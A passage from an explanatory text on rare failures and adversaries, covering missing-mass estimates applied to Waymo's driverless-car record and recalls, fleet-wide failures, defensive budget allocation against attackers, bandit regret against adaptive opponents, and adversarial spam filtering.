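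The formula gives very different results for Koopman's two lists. If each mile counts as an observation, a billion miles with the long list would produce about 990 kinds of surprise that occur exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion gives 0.99 new surprises per million miles, the rate that would remain after the developers had fixed everything they found. With the short list, almost no kind would occur only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. A large number of one-off failures in a log therefore suggests that many more kinds are still to come.

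Someone still has to decide what counts as one kind. The flooded road in San Antonio and the water spouting from manholes on Oak Street could both be labeled "flood" or counted as two one-off events. Narrower categories give a higher estimate of the missing mass, and the formula doesn't specify which categories to use.

Real surprises are also not all equally rare. Suppose that developers rank them from most to least common, and that the probability of the $i$-th kind is proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1 so that the probabilities have a finite sum. After $n$ observations, the developers have probably seen the kinds with a probability above roughly $1/n$. These are about the first $n^{1/a}$ kinds in the ranking. Adding up the rest gives a missing mass that shrinks in proportion to

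$$n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

The smaller $a$ is, the heavier the tail, and the less each extra mile helps.

| $a$ | Cut in missing mass from 1,000 times more data | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9-fold | 100 billion times more |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 1,000 times more |
| 2 | 32-fold | 100 times more |
| 3 | 100-fold | 32 times more |

At $a = 1.5$, a company that went from a million miles to a billion would cut its missing mass tenfold. It would need a trillion miles for the next tenfold cut.

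A small missing mass can still contain the worst cases, because the formula measures how often surprises happen, not how much harm they do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Data on a million Powerball tickets would probably include no grand prize, even though people care about that prize most.

All these calculations assume that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Koopman's arithmetic also assumes that developers can fix whatever they find. The record of driverless cars in 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt both assumptions, although the cars' crash rates have been very good.

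### Waymo's crash record

The table compares Waymo's cars with human drivers up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human figures from police records in the same areas and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also adjusts the human rate upwards, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached the same overall conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. To try to make the comparison fair, the researchers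 counted only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them.

The improvement is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles over a distance in which human drivers would have had 404. Intersections are common, and the fleet has driven through them many times. Waymo points out that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly encounters pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. Most human drivers would meet such emergencies only occasionally.

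Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its figures exclude freeways, where it has driven fewer miles. And a crash rate leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody, including two kinds that led to recalls.

### Fixes that did not last

Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. But according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

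Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September, found the cause in October, and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

School buses were as common and as easy to see as before, so $P$ had stayed the same, but $E_f$, the set of inputs the model gets wrong, had grown. Waymo's years of driving correctly past buses were evidence about older versions of the software and only weak evidence about the new one. Every update makes the earlier record somewhat less reliable as evidence, including updates meant to fix a rare failure. The school bus fault was found within weeks because the cars met so many buses. By contrast, the recall over flooded roads covers software going back to March 2022, so the fleet had probably driven most of its first 220 million miles with that weakness.

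The school-bus problem also continued after Waymo's fix. Austin's school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate and noted that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished the update, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

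Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. In spring 2026, some Waymo cars failed to recognise the zones, and others drove into them because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). All of the affected cars had new software by 29 June. Yet the fleet had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Two days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways, with regulators citing "recurring incursions", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country.

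Eleven incidents could still be an improvement if the cars handled many other closures correctly. However, in Koopman's example of the long list, developers fix every surprise they find and still make almost no progress. If some fixes fail, they need more data for the same result. Koopman speculates that bad behavior is harder to remove with end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into driving.

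### When one event affects the whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and many of them stopped in the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when a car had low confidence in a decision, it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to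 their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Ordinary days would not lead anyone to expect many cars to need help at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars independently needs help for one minute in every 1,000. On average, one car needs help at any moment, and the chance that ten or more need it at once is about one in nine million, so ten assistants would seem ample. But if a power cut makes a tenth of the cars ask for help in the same minute, ten assistants have 100 cars to help. One bad evening barely changes the yearly average, so a company that plans from the average will have too few staff when a power cut happens.

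Robotaxis also blocked one another, according to commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so someone might have to move particular cars before others could leave. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as a separate problem.

Shared events also provide less data than they seem to. Waymo learned a good deal about dark signals from the 7,000 examples, but they amount to one observation of how its fleet copes with a city-wide power cut. By the rule of three, a company whose fleet had handled 30 such power cuts without trouble could claim only that it would fail in fewer than about one in ten. Doubling the number of cars in San Francisco would not produce more power cuts there. Operating in more cities would, but it would also expose the fleet to other local surprises.

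Cars that run identical software are more likely to fail together. Waymo recorded five construction-zone events in Phoenix on a single day in April 2026, and on 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Human drivers also make mistakes at road closures, but they differ in experience and attention, so one driver's mistake is a weaker guide to what the next will do. If one Waymo misreads a closure, others that meet it in similar conditions will probably misread it too.

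The San Antonio flood, by contrast, involved a single empty car. Driving more miles is a reasonable way to find failures like this, since each car has a separate chance of meeting one. Storms, earthquakes and power cuts can make many cars fail at once, and a company has to plan for that without waiting for a large sample. Koopman urges companies to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one, and to arrange enough remote staff for a sudden surge in requests.

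### Asking a human

Koopman doesn't think developers can catch every rare situation. He argues that the supply is practically endless, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a pedestrian might rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let her cross if she wants to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until he turns it round. The training data for any serious driverless car will include people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

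People have gaps in their experience too, but they often notice that something is odd and slow down. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something about the scene felt risky, and he then saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash he couldn't see. He didn't need to have seen that exact situation before, because slowing down was a good response to many things it might have been.

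Driverless cars get some of this common sense from remote assistants, whom Koopman considers essential for general robotaxi service. This works only if the car recognises when it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve it, and gives the right answer. Recognising the need for help is especially hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The car in San Antonio detected the flood water but drove on.

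The assistant can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had "active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and the Waymo had been the first to stop. In this case, the car would have done better to stay stopped than to follow the assistant's answer. The incident also makes the November update harder to judge, because the car did stop and drove on only after a human mistake that the update was not designed to prevent.

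Waymo replies that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It adds that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry best practices. The disagreement is about whether the cars will need less help as they learn, not whether they need it now.

### The case that the tail is shrinking

Developers have three main ways to reduce the number of surprises: fleet data, simulation and general-purpose models. A larger fleet records more rare events, and developers can use what one car records to improve every car. Simulation lets them replay an event with changes, such as a faster cyclist or a wetter road. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of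 them when it replaced the one who had to respond. Developers can also search a simulator for scenes that the car gets wrong.

Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation only tests what people have thought of. General-purpose models may weaken this objection, because they learn from large collections of text, images and video that have little to do with driving. They might recognise a flooded road or a fallen crane even if no car in the fleet had recorded one. Koopman expects training data made by generative AI to help with some combinations of ordinary things, but doubts it will be enough.

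How much these methods can achieve depends on whether learning to handle one surprise also makes a car better at handling others. Suppose each fix in Koopman's example also corrects 999 related kinds that nobody has seen yet. The 100,000 kinds then form 100 families, each appearing once every 100 million miles, which makes the long list equivalent to the short one. If each fix corrects only the exact situation that prompted it, a billion miles of driving will make almost no difference.

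Evidence supports both possibilities. In Atlanta, where Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles by June 2026, they had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for the whole fleet and 6.44 for local human drivers. Much of what the software had learned elsewhere must have carried over. The fleet's overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both March and June, although it drove 23% further in between. But crash rates mostly reflect common situations, and the repeated failures at school buses and lane closures suggest that fixes for unusual situations are often narrower.

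Koopman says that developers were never going to catch every case, but that they may not need to if they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. That looks too pessimistic for ordinary city streets, where the injury figures already show a much lower risk than for human drivers. His doubts are more convincing for rare disasters and events that affect a whole fleet, because a good average over 271 million miles is little evidence about either.

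### What a changing road does to the calculation

The stable-world principle depends on plentiful data as well as stability. Even if roads never changed, data could be plentiful for one part of driving and scarce for another. Waymo's cars have encountered thousands of drivers at intersections but few floods deep enough to stop them. Judging whether driving as a whole suits a complex model would hide this difference.

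Companies can cover some of the gaps with simple rules. When Waymo suspends service before a storm or keeps its cars off freeways, it needs only a weather forecast or a map, and the model doesn't have to recognize the danger. Koopman recommends a similar approach inside the car, where a learned "doer" chooses actions and a simpler "checker" blocks those outside set limits. The checker can reliably enforce a speed limit, but it can't keep the car out of a closed lane if the car's cameras and software have registered the lane as open.

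Roads do change, however, as manufacturers release new vehicles, cities redesign junctions, and people start using new kinds of scooter. The process that generates driving situations therefore changes over time, and the list of possible situations is also open-ended. This natural distribution shift adds new kinds of cases and gradually makes old data less useful.

Suppose a recorded mile stays useful for five years. Then the $n$ in the missing-mass formula can never exceed the distance the fleet drives in five years. If the fleet stays the same size, its missing mass will stop falling at some level above zero. With $a = 1.5$, doubling the fleet would lower that level by only about 21%.

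Slow drift gives developers time to react. A new type of scooter will appear on a few streets before it is everywhere, and the cars can record it as it spreads. A company's own expansion can change the distribution much faster. The areas in Waymo's crash data get little or no snow, so those 271 million miles provide very little evidence about how its cars would perform in a northern winter.

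## How does an opponent change the calculation of risk?

Suppose a model gets one input in a million wrong and receives 10,000 random inputs a day. It will fail about once every 100 days, and its owners might reasonably decide to spend their money on something else. But a scammer can search for failures, as the one who tried 200 wordings did. If he tries $N$ random variants of a message, he has a $1-(1-p)^N$ chance of finding one that works, where $p$ is the model's error rate. That chance is about 63% with a million tries and about 95% with three million.

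A variant that works once usually keeps working until the developers fix the model. Someone who sends it 1,000 times a day for a week causes 7,000 failures, as many as random inputs would cause in about 1,900 years. Methods that estimate unseen cases from a test log, such as the rule of three, don't help because they assume nobody is choosing the cases.

### What a search costs

Searching blindly takes a million tries, but feedback can greatly reduce that number. A thief opening a lock with four dials of ten digits may need 10,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs at most 40. A filter that reports a spam score gives a scammer similar feedback, because he can keep any change that lowers the score and build on it.

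People can also divide the work. A thousand scammers who each try 1,000 variants have the same 63% chance between them as one scammer who tries a million. If they share the result, all of them can use it.

Identical copies of a model multiply the damage again. If 100 companies run the same filter, a message that gets past one gets past all of them. If their filters had unrelated errors, the scammer would have to search again for each one. But separately built models often share errors, as KataGo and other strong Go programs did.

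The cost of each try limits how much an attacker will search. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each try, a blind search takes $1/p$ tries on average to find it, so at a cost of $c$ per try, finding it costs about $c/p$. At one cent a try, a one-in-a-million failure costs $10,000 to find. A scammer who expects to earn $2,000 from it before the developers fix it would lose money by looking. Developers can therefore discourage a search by making failures rarer, making tries more expensive (for example, by limiting new accounts), or fixing failures quickly. These measures won't stop an attacker who doesn't care about money.

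### Average harm and worst-case harm

Let $L(x)$ be the harm that input $x$ causes, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that an opponent could produce. Then

$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_x P(x)\,L(x), \qquad \text{worst-case loss}=\max_{x\in A} L(x).$$

The expected loss weights each harm by how often it occurs, so a very rare input hardly affects it. The worst-case loss doesn't depend on frequency, so one rare input can determine it. The harm a real opponent can cause usually falls between the two. An opponent who tries one random input causes the expected loss on average. With $N$ tries, he can use the most harmful of $N$ random inputs, which gets closer to the worst case as $N$ grows.

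Unlike earthquakes, terrorists may choose to hit the weakest building in a region. According to Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, al-Qaeda watched its costs, learned from earlier attacks, and switched targets when security improved at the one it had chosen.

An opponent changes how a defender should spend a limited budget. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves the problem for sites where each unit of spending has a constant effect. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk.

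Suppose a city has two bridges, each of which would suffer $10 million of damage if struck. The city has $6 million to spend on defences, and each million spent on a bridge reduces the damage there by a million. One flood is coming, with a 70% chance of hitting the north bridge and a 30% chance of hitting the south one. A saboteur would instead look at the defences and attack whichever bridge would suffer more.

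| Spending on north and south bridges | Average flood damage | Damage by the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million and nothing | $5.8 million | $10 million |
| $4.2 million and $1.8 million (in proportion to risk) | $6.5 million | $8.2 million |
| $3 million each | $7 million | $7 million |

Spreading the money can mean dividing it unequally. If the north bridge were worth far more, the city should protect it first, until the saboteur had no reason to prefer it.

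### When a defence works better against an opponent

Opponents do more harm than chance, but a given defence may also prevent more loss against them. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) compares an attacker who always picks the most valuable unprotected target with a threat equally likely to hit any target. It uses estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, starting with $413 million for New York and $115 million for Chicago, and assumes for simplicity that protection works perfectly.

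Protecting New York sends the attacker to Chicago and saves $298 million. The same protection saves an average of $41.3 million against the random threat, which had only a one-in-ten chance of hitting New York. Protection saves more against the attacker because the defender knows where he wants to strike. Averaged over plans that protect between one and ten cities, defence saved 53% of the total value from the attacker and less than 9% from the random threat. Even with New York protected, the attacker does more damage: $115 million in Chicago, compared with an average of about $31 million from the random threat.

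The result reverses when many targets have nearly the same value. Bier and Gutfraind made up a second list, in which the top two targets were worth 719 and 712. Protecting the top target reduces the attacker's damage by only 7, because he then attacks the second, but reduces the average damage from chance by about 72. The average savings were 2.5% against the attacker and 5.9% against chance. In such cases, they recommend looking at other measures, such as deterrence or a better emergency response.

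A bank vault is more like New York than like the second list. Spam resembles the second list, because a scammer has a huge number of wordings that would work about equally well. The ring attacks on KataGo also resembled it, because blocking one variant left others that worked nearly as well.

The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. In another of their examples, the defender protects Chicago's O'Hare because it has the most departures, but the attacker chooses airports by the population of the surrounding city. The attacker would have attacked Los Angeles anyway, so protecting O'Hare achieves nothing.

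### When nobody knows whether there is an opponent

A defender may be unsure whether an attacker is responding to the defences at all. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, gave this possibility a probability $q$. Their defender minimises

$$q \times (\text{worst-case loss}) + (1-q) \times (\text{average loss}),$$

where the loss at each city already allows for the chance that an attack there fails. They applied this to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million that the federal government gave them for security in 2004.

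If the attacker was certain to choose at random between New York and Chicago, regardless of the defences, the best plan gave about $400 million to New York, $273 million to Chicago and nothing to any other city. If there was an 80% chance that the attacker would respond to the defences, the best plan funded six cities, although Philadelphia got only about half a million dollars.

Shan and Zhuang then found that wrongly assuming the attacker responds usually did less harm than wrongly assuming he doesn't. The advice changed only when the probability that he doesn't respond passed a threshold, which was at least 73% in their main set of cases. One reason is that the non-strategic attackers in these cases also went for the most valuable cities, which a plan against a strategic attacker protects anyway. The threshold can fall below 50% in extreme cases, so assuming that the attacker responds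 is a reasonable default but not always the better choice.

### Forecasts that an attacker can use

The US Department of Homeland Security has calculated terrorism risk by multiplying three numbers: the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the harm it would then do. Engineers developed this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that it can fail badly when one of the numbers depends on what an attacker knows.

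Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the middle one. The forecast is self-defeating, because the attacks ranked highest now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. Their forecast is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted his choice just as well. Earthquake forecasts have neither problem, because publishing one doesn't change whether an earthquake happens.

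Keeping the forecasts secret would solve both of these problems. Brown and Cox therefore add an example in which the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. He has the resources for only one of two attacks. Everyone knows that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, not about how many people die.

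B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would give it a probability of 100% and put the whole budget there. But suppose that the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Compared with no defence, the two plans save

$$\text{B only: } 0.6\times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000 \text{ lives},$$

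$$\text{both: } 0.6\times 800{,}000 + 0.4\times 0.3\times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000 \text{ lives}.$$

Splitting the defence therefore saves 36,000 more lives on average. The mistake was to predict the attacker's choice from what he knew before doing his research. The estimates of each attack's chance of success were correct.

If the research could change the odds only slightly, the attacker would choose B whatever he learned, and defending B would be correct. If he could investigate both attacks fully, he would use A whenever it would work (in the version that Brown and Cox consider), use B if only B would work, and otherwise not attack. The table extends their calculation to all three cases and shows how many people would still die on average.

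| What the attacker can find out | Chance that he tries A | Chance that he tries B | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if both are defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest across the cases that the defender can't rule out. That plan is the split defence, which never leaves more than 144,000 expected deaths. It leads to an extra 60,000 deaths if the attacker knows nothing useful.

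They also say that the risk is lowest in the last case, because the attacker sometimes gives up. Their numbers don't support this if risk means successful attacks. The attacker's chance of success is 72% in both cases with research and 60% without it. Research lets him avoid attacks that would have failed, which doesn't help the defender.

The example also suggests that risk can be hard to calculate even when the list of possibilities is closed. The defender knows both possible attacks and what each would do, as in Gigerenzer's small world, but she can't calculate the probability of either until she knows what the attacker can find out.

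### Can the same kind of probability serve for both?

The paper that Brown and Cox were answering, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), takes the opposite view. It argues that all probabilities depend on what the person assigning them knows. An engineer who gives a pump a 10% chance of failing is summarising her knowledge of pumps, and an analyst who gives a port a 10% chance of being attacked is doing the same for terrorists. Ezell and colleagues therefore saw "no fundamental difference" between the two. According to Rios and Rios Insua, the paper defended standard tools such as event trees, which break an accident or attack into a sequence of steps and give each step a probability.

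The example with attacks A and B shows that Brown and Cox's point about probability is correct. A defender who knows that the attacker can research B can give the attacks probabilities of 40% and 60%, take the average as usual, and conclude that she should split the defence. If she doesn't know whether he can do the research, she can give that a probability too. If only the first two rows of the table are possible, defending B alone is better when she thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that he can't find out anything useful. They accept that analysts can model an attacker's information with decision trees or game trees, but complain that analysts usually skip this step and ask experts for a single probability of attack.

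The main difficulty is that this probability depends on the defence. The chance of an earthquake is the same whether or not a city reinforces its bridges, so an analyst can estimate it first and choose a defence afterwards. When the threat is an attacker, the analyst needs a separate probability for each defence plan she is considering. The attacker in the example doesn't react to the defence, because he cares only about success. If he wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences, even without research he would respond to a heavily defended B by attacking A. That would cause 300,000 deaths on average, compared with 120,000 if the defender had protected both.

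Past data can hide this dependence. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has succeeded in 46% of past attempts and attack B in 11%, so A seems to need more protection. But elite teams made most of the attempts at A, and ordinary members made nearly all the attempts at B. Elite teams succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary members succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If extra protection at A makes both groups switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

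Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur in data about natural hazards too. A hospital's death rate may look bad only because the hospital takes the sickest patients. Unlike natural hazards, the attackers respond by moving when the defender acts on the misleading average.

Timing raises a similar problem. A patient attacker waits until conditions are good, so his attacks succeed more often than a hurried attacker's. Woo models this with two states of security, relaxed and strict, and assumes for illustration that major attacks succeed only when security is relaxed. Each success makes security strict, and it then gradually relaxes. If attackers take a year on average to succeed once security has relaxed, and security takes four years to relax, a major attack will succeed every five years on average. The years without a successful attack don't show that the attackers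 have become weaker.

So the standard probabilities can work for both kinds of risk, as long as the analyst works out how the attacker will respond before estimating them. This is hard to do, since the defender often knows least about the attacker's knowledge and aims.

### Learning in a rigged casino

In the examples so far, the defender chooses once. Many defenders choose repeatedly and can learn from the results, as when a company keeps adjusting its filter. Mathematicians study this kind of learning using slot machines as a model.

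Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a gambler who faces a row of machines and chooses one for each coin. She sees only what that machine pays. To find the best one, she has to spend some coins on machines that may be bad. Her regret after $T$ coins is the difference between what the best single machine would have paid her and what she received:

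$$R_T=\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{i,t}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{I_t,t}.$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is what machine $i$ would pay in round $t$, between 0 and 1, and $I_t$ is the machine she chooses. If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, her average regret per coin shrinks towards zero, so in this sense she is learning.

In an honest casino, each machine pays out at random around its own fixed average. A gambler can do well by estimating the highest average each machine could plausibly have, given its results so far, and playing the machine with the highest estimate. She will try a machine she knows little about, because it might be excellent, and play it less as bad results accumulate. Her expected regret, measured against always playing the machine with the best average, then grows only like $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of plays.

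In a rigged casino with two machines, the owner sets every payout. If the gambler follows a fixed method, the owner can work out which machine she will choose next, make it pay 0, and make the other pay 1. After $T$ coins she has won nothing, but the two machines' payouts add up to $T$, so one of them would have paid at least $T/2$ if she had played it every time. Her regret, which is the difference between that amount and her winnings, therefore grows linearly with the number of coins.

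She can avoid this by choosing at random. An algorithm called Exp3 gives each machine a probability, which falls as its estimated losses rise. Since the gambler sees only the machine that she played, the algorithm divides each loss by the probability of having chosen that machine. Losses on rarely played machines therefore count for more, which makes up for how seldom she sees them. The owner may know all the probabilities, but he can't know which machine she will pick. With $K$ machines, her expected regret is at most

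$$\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$$

for any sequence of payouts that the owner fixes in advance, however maliciously. With two machines and a million coins, that is about 1,665, or less than 0.2% of the most that a machine could have paid.

Learning against an opponent is possible partly because regret is a modest standard. It compares the gambler with the best single machine, not with the best possible choice in every round. If the owner makes every machine pay almost nothing, the gambler will lose nearly all her money but have very little regret. Likewise, a company whose filter has low regret has done about as well as the best of the fixed filters it could choose from, but those filters may all have been poor.

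The gap between $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ also makes opponents look worse than they are. The $\log T$ result depends on a fixed difference between the best machine and the others. If one machine pays out 50% of the time and another 50.1%, a million coins are barely enough to tell them apart. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that no strategy can guarantee better than about $\sqrt{T}$ across all honest casinos, because in some the difference is this small. An owner who fixes his payouts in advance is therefore hardly worse for the player than the hardest honest casino.

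### When the casino owner reacts

An owner who watches the gambler and changes the payouts in response is a more serious problem. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) shows that the usual kind of regret guarantee still holds against such an opponent, with high probability. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that the guarantee then loses much of its meaning. Regret compares what the gambler won with what another machine would have paid, given the payouts that the owner actually set. If she had played that machine throughout, he would have set different payouts in response.

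A learner could even achieve low regret by acting foolishly. Suppose that whenever the gambler plays a certain machine, the owner makes every machine pay nothing in the next round. If she plays it every time, no machine pays anything after the first round. Her regret stays tiny because it compares her winnings with what another machine would have paid under those same payouts, even though her own choices reduced them to zero.

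Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, policy regret. It compares the gambler's winnings with what she would have won by playing the best single machine from the start, given how the owner would have reacted. They prove that no strategy can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose there are two machines and the gambler is at least 50% likely to start with the left one. The owner decides that if she does, no machine will ever pay again, and that if she starts with the right one, every machine will always pay in full. Her ordinary regret is zero, because both machines always pay the same. Her expected policy regret is at least about half of the maximum total payout, and nothing she learns later can reduce it.

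That owner is an extreme case, but some real mistakes are similar. If a company accidentally publishes the code of its fraud detector, criminals can keep a copy, so the company can't undo the mistake.

The gambler can do better if the owner reacts only to her last few moves. She plays one machine for a block of rounds longer than his memory, so that his reactions settle, and counts the average result as a single observation. She learns more slowly because she gets fewer observations, but her policy regret grows only like $T^{2/3}$. The table shows how quickly each rate grows, leaving out the constants. Its last two rows refer to policy regret.

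| Who sets the payouts | Growth of regret | At 10,000 rounds | At 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with a fixed gap between the best machine and the rest | $\log T$ | 9 | 14 |
| Anyone, if the payouts are fixed in advance | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| An opponent who reacts but has a short memory | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 |
| An opponent who reacts and never forgets | $T$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

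Later work runs into the same limit. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) bounds ordinary regret by assuming that the opponent can respond only after a delay. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an AI assistant who share a goal, where the assistant must infer what the person wants from a limited set of messages. If whatever sets the person's wants can react to what the pair has learned so far, there are games in which every learning algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. With two possible messages, the regret is at least $T/6$. The paper's positive results therefore assume that nothing reacts to the learners. That assumption is natural for weather, but a company facing fraudsters would have to show that the fraudsters are slow or forgetful before relying on it.

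## What have spam, fraud and content moderation shown?

Spammers and card fraudsters have been trying to evade automated detectors for more than twenty years, and people now alter banned videos and words to get them past moderation on social networks. Company and government records give a rough idea of how quickly these groups adapt and what slows them down.

### Spam filtering as a game

A spammer wants a message to reach as many people as possible, and sending one more copy costs him almost nothing. In 2004, the standard filter used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail. Roughly speaking, it gives each word $w$ a score,

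$$s(w)=\ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{genuine})},$$

adds up the scores in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. "Free" might score 2 and "seminar" might score −2. These filters worked well at first, but spammers soon learned to add innocent words until the total fell below the limit.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game in which both sides gain and lose points. They knew of no earlier systematic treatment, and *Adversarial classification* (2018), a separate paper with the same main title, calls theirs pioneering. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word he adds. He looks for the changes that will get a message past the filter for the fewest points, and leaves the message alone if he would lose more than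 he would gain. The filter's owner gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for each spam message that gets through, and loses at least ten for each genuine message that the filter blocks.

The researchers then built a filter that expects these disguises. For each incoming message $x'$, it considers every spam message $x$ that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

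$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the version of $x$ that the spammer would send. An ordinary filter passes a message if harmless words bring its spam score just under the limit. The new filter treats that message as suspicious, because a spammer trying to change as little as possible would have stopped adding them at that point.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a genuine message carried a ten-point penalty.

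| What the spammer could do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Swap up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The new filter missed about as much of the altered spam as the ordinary filter had missed before any tampering. It also blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Using synonyms gave the spammer fewer options, but those disguises were harder for the new filter to detect.

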